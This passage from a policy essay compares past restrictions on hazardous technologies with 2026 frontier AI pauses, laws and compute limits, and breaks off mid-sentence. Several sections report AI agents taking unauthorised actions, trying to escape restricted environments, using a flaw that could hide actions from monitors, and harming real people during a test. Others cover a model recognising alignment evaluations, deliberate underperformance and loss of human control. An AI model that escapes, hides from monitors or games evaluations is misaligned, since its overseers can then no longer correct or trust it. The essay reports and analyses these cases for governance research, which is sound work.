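Using weakened bacteria resolved the deadlock at Asilomar, but Adamala and colleagues reject that solution for mirror bacteria. They argue that once someone had built a mirror bacterium that could live only in the laboratory, others could remove the safeguards or repeat the method without them. They want funders to refuse any project that aims to create mirror bacteria, and they would also stop anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, since some may make long-lasting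 drugs.

Restraint here means giving up unusually little. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) point out in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary, that ordinary chemistry can already make the useful molecules.

Building a mirror bacterium would also be expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort might cost $500 million to $1 billion, which few funders could supply. But they add that a funding ban works only if most large funders join, because a researcher refused by one agency can apply to another.

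Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror life. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that others thought it unwise to call for moratoriums before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible.

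Much of what has followed is advice. At the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting, participants signed an entreaty against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists an endorsement by Germany's biological safety commission in September 2025 and a briefing by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers in March 2026. In a joint statement quoted in GCBR Organization Updates (2026), an American and a Chinese arms-control group agreed that "such organisms should never be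 created".

The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, goes beyond advice and bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. As in 1976, the government enforces its rules through grants, and an institution that breaks them can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal funding for the life sciences. Officials must review the policy at least every four years. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funds to follow it, and it acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. By September 2026 no government had banned mirror-life research by statute, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy.

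This restriction is well ahead of knowledge, but researchers have given up very little for it so far. BBC Science Focus reports no known group trying to make a mirror organism, and experts in the article estimate that making one is 10 to 30 years away. The mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell, presents a harder choice. It could make useful mirror molecules easier to manufacture, but it would also remove a large obstacle to making a mirror bacterium. Scientists have not agreed on whether to build one.

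### Comparing the five cases

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Greenhouse gases | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some dissent |
| Countable target | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Affordable restraint | Yes | Yes | For motorists, not sellers | No, though costs are falling | Yes |
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
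| Lever over holdouts | Grants | Trade | None at federal level | Weak | Grants |
| Revisable rule | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Graded rules | Binding cuts | One-year halt, then sales | Late and mostly voluntary limits | US funding ban |

All five cases had a credible mechanism, so its presence cannot explain why some were restricted and others were not. A mechanism may still be necessary for restriction. Each case began with specialists raising an alarm, and an alarm without a mechanism would probably not be on the list.

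A countable target and a small number of actors do not explain why restriction ran ahead of knowledge in some cases and not others, since leaded petrol had both. Having few actors may even hinder restriction, because a handful of sellers with a patent can organise their defence as easily as regulators can find them. Leaded petrol had no revisable rule, but the Paris Agreement, which has countries submit new targets every five years, has not produced deep emissions cuts.

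The remaining conditions are that restraint was bearable for those who had to accept it and that there was some way to pressure holdouts. The three restricted cases met both, at least in part. With leaded petrol, there was no federal means of pressuring holdouts, and restraint threatened sellers' profits. With greenhouse gases, the means of pressure were weak and restraint was expensive. We cannot tell from the table which condition matters more, because the two vary together.

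The argument about cost also risks being circular, because anyone who knows that governments restricted CFCs will be inclined to call the restriction affordable. The safest check is what people expected to pay before they decided. Those expectations differed so much between the ozone treaty and Kyoto that the contrast would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. The check is weaker for leaded petrol, because the judgment that motorists could have managed with alcohol relies partly on hindsight.

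### Which conditions people can create

The easiest condition to create is that a rule can be revised, because drafters can write this into the rule itself. NIH was slow to do so, which kept some rules in force after its own evidence had undermined them.

People can also create leverage over holdouts by controlling something they want, such as research money or access to markets. The European Union is trying something similar for the climate, with a charge, in effect since January 2026, on the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel and cement. Such leverage doesn't work on an actor who wants nothing from the people who have it. Signatories of the 2025 entreaty argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint is not enough, because once the technology exists, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently determined person from using it.

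How burdensome a restriction is depends partly on its design. The aerosol bans, the Multilateral Fund and Brenner's weakened bacteria all made restraint easier, but each depended on a substitute or safeguard that happened to be chemically or biologically possible. In the 1990s, no fund of a plausible size could have covered the difference in cost between coal and oil and their alternatives.

Drafters can also make a target easier to count, as they did by defining consumption in the Montreal Protocol. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, which would give regulators something to count before any mirror bacteria exist.

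The mechanism and the number of actors depend mostly on the technology. Research can reveal a mechanism only if one exists. The number of actors usually grows as a technique gets cheaper, as the UN advisers expect to happen with mirror life, so timing matters a great deal. *The Biorisk Question*, by the biotechnology company Asimov, quotes Berg, who believed that Asilomar succeeded because the scientists finished before "an entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed". He doubted that the same model would work for later technologies, which often involve economic self-interest from the start.

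But acting early means acting when people know least. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easiest to control before anyone can tell what needs controlling. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists who warned against mirror life, would accept acting with that little knowledge. He wants the limit set well short of a living mirror cell, because a limit set just before the disaster leaves no margin if somebody slightly exceeds it. An early limit is more likely to forbid something harmless, though, and the mirror ribosome may turn out to be an example.

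## What frontier AI developers and governments have restricted so far

AI researchers met at Asilomar long before any leading developer agreed to limits on its work. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought them to the conference centre the biologists had used and drew up 23 principles for AI. These included cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on systems designed for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Unlike the biologists' statement of 1975, the AI principles did not name any experiments to postpone. Nobody was assigned to check compliance either, so a company could endorse all 23 without changing what it did.

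In March 2023, the institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if developers would not. More than 30,000 people signed, but few of them ran the projects the letter was meant to pause, and no leading developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company that July.

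### Pauses that followed incidents

The leading developers began to halt training in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) took unauthorised actions on computer systems outside their tests.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The company used the time to test its defences and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no fixed end date, while it gathered evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended.

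OpenAI also began requiring automated monitors to watch all reinforcement learning that involved tools on models above a certain capability. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Unlike the two-week pause, this demand on computing power lasts as long as the rule does.

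Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed at the end of August that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. The company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system to block attempts to escape a test.

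OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training of its most capable models, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, so the pause lasted less than a month. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

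Outsiders could check parts of this. Both companies brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review the incidents. In a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Reviewing an incident also doesn't confirm that training has stopped, and the public record of how long the pauses lasted and what they covered consists mainly of the companies' own announcements.

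Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit AI standards body, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### A limit written in advance

OpenAI also restricted Astra, a model not involved in the summer's main incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached what it calls the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra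 that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI was following its own *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. The rule is unusual because it can stop work inside the company, while most AI safety rules apply at release. The framework dates from December 2023, well before the incidents.

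The restriction on Astra fits the definition of precaution better than the training pauses do. OpenAI stopped some of the work because it could not show that the model was below the Critical level, although nobody had shown that the model was at that level. The strong form of the precautionary principle would also put the burden of proof on the developer. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided what counted as enough protection. Under the framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

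The restriction did not delay the model for long. A significant number of Astra tasks were still paused on 18 August, but OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That was at most five weeks after the first announcement.

### Calls for a way to slow down

That summer more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if needed, but did not ask for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Nolan reports that both companies endorsed it within hours. The 2023 appeal, by contrast, had come mostly from outside the leading companies. The incidents had prompted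 the letter, but its signatories were most concerned about a danger still to come.

Amodei followed with an essay in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later summarised its plan in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- Companies would take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees.
- Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI.
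- The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to working with the evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and has since begun working with some of those evaluators. This makes later restrictions easier to check, but it is not itself a restriction.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting before the essay appeared, Siddiqui reports. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman responded to the later calls for pacing by backing safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but added that pacing did not mean stopping. Amodei agrees on that point and calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

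### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the protection of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects including alignment.

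Amodei says that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about a particular one caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The claim that the delay was proactive is fair for this model, but the company had paused training after incidents only months earlier, and those incidents had given everyone in the industry a reason to re-examine security.

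The other restriction concerns recursive self-improvement. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz describes the wait as experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit. The wait may get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

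To illustrate how much the length matters, using invented numbers, suppose a company needs 90 days to build each new model once it is using the previous one in its research.

| Wait before each new model may help | Days per generation | Generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 104 | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 150 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 180 | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, the 14-day wait slows the cycle by about a seventh, and the 90-day wait halves its speed. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait. But the effect would grow as AI did more of the research. If a generation took 30 days instead of 90, a 14-day wait would cut the number of generations in a year by nearly a third. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down.

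Someone must also decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims at greater capability, and for now Anthropic does. Its embedded evaluators have access similar to that of employees, so they may be able to see whether it keeps to the wait.

Amodei wants Congress to turn these steps into law and proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Only the speed limits and pacing would directly hold a developer back. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cold reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

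On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman added that these limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own capabilities grew. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would restrict how fast AI improves. OpenAI presented its text as a starting point for shared standards, whereas Anthropic's delay had already begun.

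### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting. The companies promised four layers of oversight for frontier AI, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny.

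The accord is voluntary and, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, creates no legally binding rules. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports, however, that the signatories left open the possibility of putting it into law. The companies promise to oversee their models, but not to cap the models' capability or the pace of training. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor might find a fault serious enough for a board to stop a project, but the decision would still be the company's.

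Amodei reads it more favourably, as a call for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. If the companies carry it out, outsiders will be able to check more than they could over the summer, when they learned of most pauses only afterwards.

### State, federal and European law

American states have gone further than the federal government, though less far than some legislators wanted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later. That law took effect in January 2026 and contains no such ban.

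California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

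New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the payments publication The Paypers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the one Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign that December follows California's law much more closely.

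Both of these laws rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Illinois addresses this weakness in SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the framework as proposed but not yet enacted. Amodei instead argues for a federal law that would mainly set a floor and let states go further in most areas.

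In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely, and strong public support. A month earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would restrict the release of advanced systems rather than ban their development. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying such systems or face fines of at least $1 million a day, and officials would study how to handle the approach of superintelligence. Lawmakers responded to the incidents of 2026 with further proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act, described on a page from the Office of Rep. Lieu. Lotz reports that at the end of November states were still leading the regulation of AI, while calls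 for new federal restrictions were building.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over frontier models. Since August 2025 its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The makers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by fining a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

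Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so Europe can take a dangerous model off its market. The Act does not require a company to get a licence before training a model, and it exempts models that a company develops solely for research and has not put on the market. It therefore affects American training runs only indirectly, because a company that wants European customers has to satisfy the Commission about the model it sells them.

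### Releases in October and November

Developers kept releasing models quickly through the autumn. OpenAI had replaced the September version of Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it had planned to begin pretraining the next generation. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

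Reports of Anthropic's November announcement differ in emphasis. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, and Lotz lists paused launches among Anthropic's voluntary steps. But Rojas notes that the pretraining delay applies to an unreleased, more powerful generation and leaves existing models on sale.

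These releases are weak evidence that the pauses had no effect. A model released in November was mostly trained earlier, so postponing a training run from November to January will delay a model due in 2027. The releases do show that neither the pauses nor the accord stopped companies from selling more capable models within weeks, and that restricting one stage of development need not slow the others.

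### Restrictions and disclosure duties

A restriction stops someone from doing something, at least for a time, whereas a disclosure duty allows it as long as they tell someone. The table sorts the main measures of 2026 by what they stop.

| Measure | What it stops | For how long | Who can check | Before or after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on Astra, August | Internal work below a security standard | Until the work meets the standard | Mainly OpenAI | Rule written before, used after |
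| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest run held longer | Mainly OpenAI | After |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Mainly Anthropic | After |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training of its most capable models | Less than a month | Mainly OpenAI | After |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of one training run | At least six weeks | Mainly Anthropic | Before, by its own account |
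| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model | Anthropic, perhaps its evaluators | Before |
| White House accord | Nothing directly | No fixed term | Company boards and auditors | After |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Nothing directly | Indefinitely | State officials, and auditors in Illinois | Mostly before |
| EU AI Act | Sale of a model, if the Commission intervenes | Indefinitely | European Commission | Before |

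Each of the companies' own measures stopped work that would otherwise have gone ahead, but only briefly and only at the company that adopted it. The American laws last much longer and cover every large developer, but they mainly require them to publish, report and submit to audits rather than restrict their work. In the European Union, an official can order a restriction, but only once the AI Act covers the model.

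SB 53 leaves each large developer to write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. A promise to stop work at a certain level of danger, such as OpenAI's rule for Critical models, can therefore become enforceable once it is part of the published framework. The developer may still weaken the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's new steps over time. If the company put the 14-day wait into its framework, California could penalise it for using a new model before the wait was over.

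## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

So far, AI developers have held back individually, for weeks at a time. A longer limit covering all of them would be closer to what the biologists and the ozone negotiators adopted. Six conditions seemed to help in those cases. The two that best distinguish the hazards people restricted from the ones they left alone are restraint that wasn't too burdensome and a way to pressure holdouts, so the answer for AI depends mainly on those two.

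### How people might lose control

Experts disagree most about whether people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains how this might happen. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting up to trillions of numerical weights rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights how it will act in situations unlike its training. If a system with unintended goals became far more capable than people, it could stop them from correcting it. It might then wipe people out deliberately, to keep them from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

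Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that AI agents with internet access went beyond their task during a cybersecurity test and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. The biologists of 1974 had no such incident to cite. But the institute could investigate its agents and change its rules afterwards, so this was far from a case of a system that nobody can correct.

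Many specialists take the rest of the account seriously. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Some forecasters expect such AI soon. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

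Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit how fast AI has effects. They complain that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics believe superintelligence would overcome these limits. They take recursive self-improvement seriously but see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. AI's successes in mathematics do not refute their view, because a computer can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a research question was worth asking.

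Kapoor and colleagues dispute how far and how fast the process would go, but they still want early warning of it. Frontier AI therefore has a mechanism that enough specialists take seriously, as recombinant DNA did in 1974, but no evidence comparable to the laboratory measurements that supported the ozone theory.

### What a limit would count

Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier AI depends on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Aaron Scher notes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an early draft of the MIRI treaty, that one H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much power as a town.

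Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Their ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of Europe's. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 of these chips would take two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so a faster secret run would need many more chips.

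A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone one year as the next, but developers can get more capability from the same amount of computation as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year, and a ban on runs above 10²⁶ would no longer stop it. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher calls this restriction one of the plan's weak points because it is hard to verify that nobody is doing the research.

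In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the model instead of the computation. He would use perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is, before its later training, about the next fragment of text, or token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's private test this average was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. These averages correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, meaning that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

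*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the score without making the model better. Suppose two models each have a total prediction error of 100 units on a passage. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the models score 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but each company also runs the test on its own private code. The companies would need a common test, and an outsider would have to keep it secret so that nobody trained on it.

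Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan warned that if companies agreed to cap pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. By his figures, the older OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 score nearly the same on the perplexity test, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. The Montreal negotiators could let countries trade one CFC against another because they had weights for converting between them, but there is no agreed weight for converting pretraining into reinforcement learning.

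Regulators could instead test what a finished model does, but models increasingly recognise tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes a good result less reassuring. NIH did not have this difficulty with weakened bacteria, which cannot recognise a test of whether they survive in bile. The institute's figure concerns tests of behaviour. Tests of capability may be more reliable, because a model would have to underperform deliberately to hide an ability.

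Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that if officials have to decide which models are too dangerous, disputes are unavoidable because risk assessment is poor. A cap on computing power has the same advantage as counting CFC production at the factory. Regulators can count chips fairly well and training runs less well, but they have no agreed way to measure danger. Frontier AI therefore meets the condition about as well as recombinant DNA did.

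### What restraint would cost

Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion around 1987 with Nvidia's stock market value, which was $4 trillion when he spoke. The first figure is presumably a year's sales, while the second reflects what investors expect over many years. But Nvidia is still far larger when measured by sales. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $115.8 billion of products in one quarter of 2026, which at an annual rate is over forty times Scher's CFC figure.

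Delaying frontier AI would also mean forgoing its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented. CFC users did not face a comparable loss, because they expected a substitute to do the same job.

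There is still a fair case that restraint would be affordable. A halt to training would leave existing models in use, which the MIRI treaty would allow. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations adapt slowly, much of the benefit of today's models is still to come, and businesses could keep gaining from them during a pause. Developers might even save money. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported. If every company stopped training at once, each could sell its existing models without fear that a rival would overtake it. Altman and Brockman say their September pause had "a real competitive cost", but that kind of cost arises mainly when rivals carry on.

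The possible benefits of restraint are also very large. Reducing a 10 per cent chance of human extinction to 9 per cent would save about 80 million lives on average. Moore's calculation for the ozone treaty in 1987 came to about a million lives. But Moore worked from a model of measured chemical reactions, whereas the 10 per cent is a judgment. Many governments do not share that judgment, so the estimated benefit will not persuade them to pay for restraint.

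The measures companies have accepted so far provide little extra time. Lifland's group used its own forecasting model to estimate how far Amodei's proposed waiting periods would postpone two milestones. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty and assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
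|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has an effect of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Governments also see AI as a source of military power. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Existing and narrower AI systems can substitute for future ones in a hospital or an office, but a general who expects an adversary to have something better will not accept them as substitutes. Governments can tolerate restraint for weeks or months if rivals share it. A halt of many years would require far greater sacrifices than the biologists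 or the CFC makers accepted, and the expected losses look more like those that kept the United States out of Kyoto.

### Few developers, and an antitrust suit

Six companies were enough for the White House accord. Most of the leading developers are American, but China is the main complication. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimated that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

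Several Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Making CFCs required a chemical plant, but somebody with a downloaded model can adapt it with much less equipment, and the developer cannot recall it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and partly for that reason they prioritize making society resilient over keeping AI from people who would misuse it.

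Having few actors also creates a legal problem. Eleven scientists could publish a letter asking everyone to stop, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

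Antitrust concerns are reasonable here, because a slowdown may benefit whichever developer is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for pacing while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. DuPont's motives in 1986 were mixed too. But DuPont asked for limits set by governments, and a law or treaty on AI would likewise remove most of the antitrust problem. There are few enough developers today for an agreement, but the number will probably grow.

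### Chips as a lever over holdouts

Training a frontier model requires advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures many of their key components, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that the factories need. Scher estimates that about three factories worldwide produce the main processors. The supply of these chips is much more concentrated than the supply of CFCs was.

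The MIRI treaty would use this bottleneck to check that countries were complying. Governments would first find the existing chips, through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would then record every new chip as it left the factory and move large groups of chips into monitored buildings. Inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were training a new model, which the treaty restricts, or running an existing one, which it allows. Scher describes several ways to do this:

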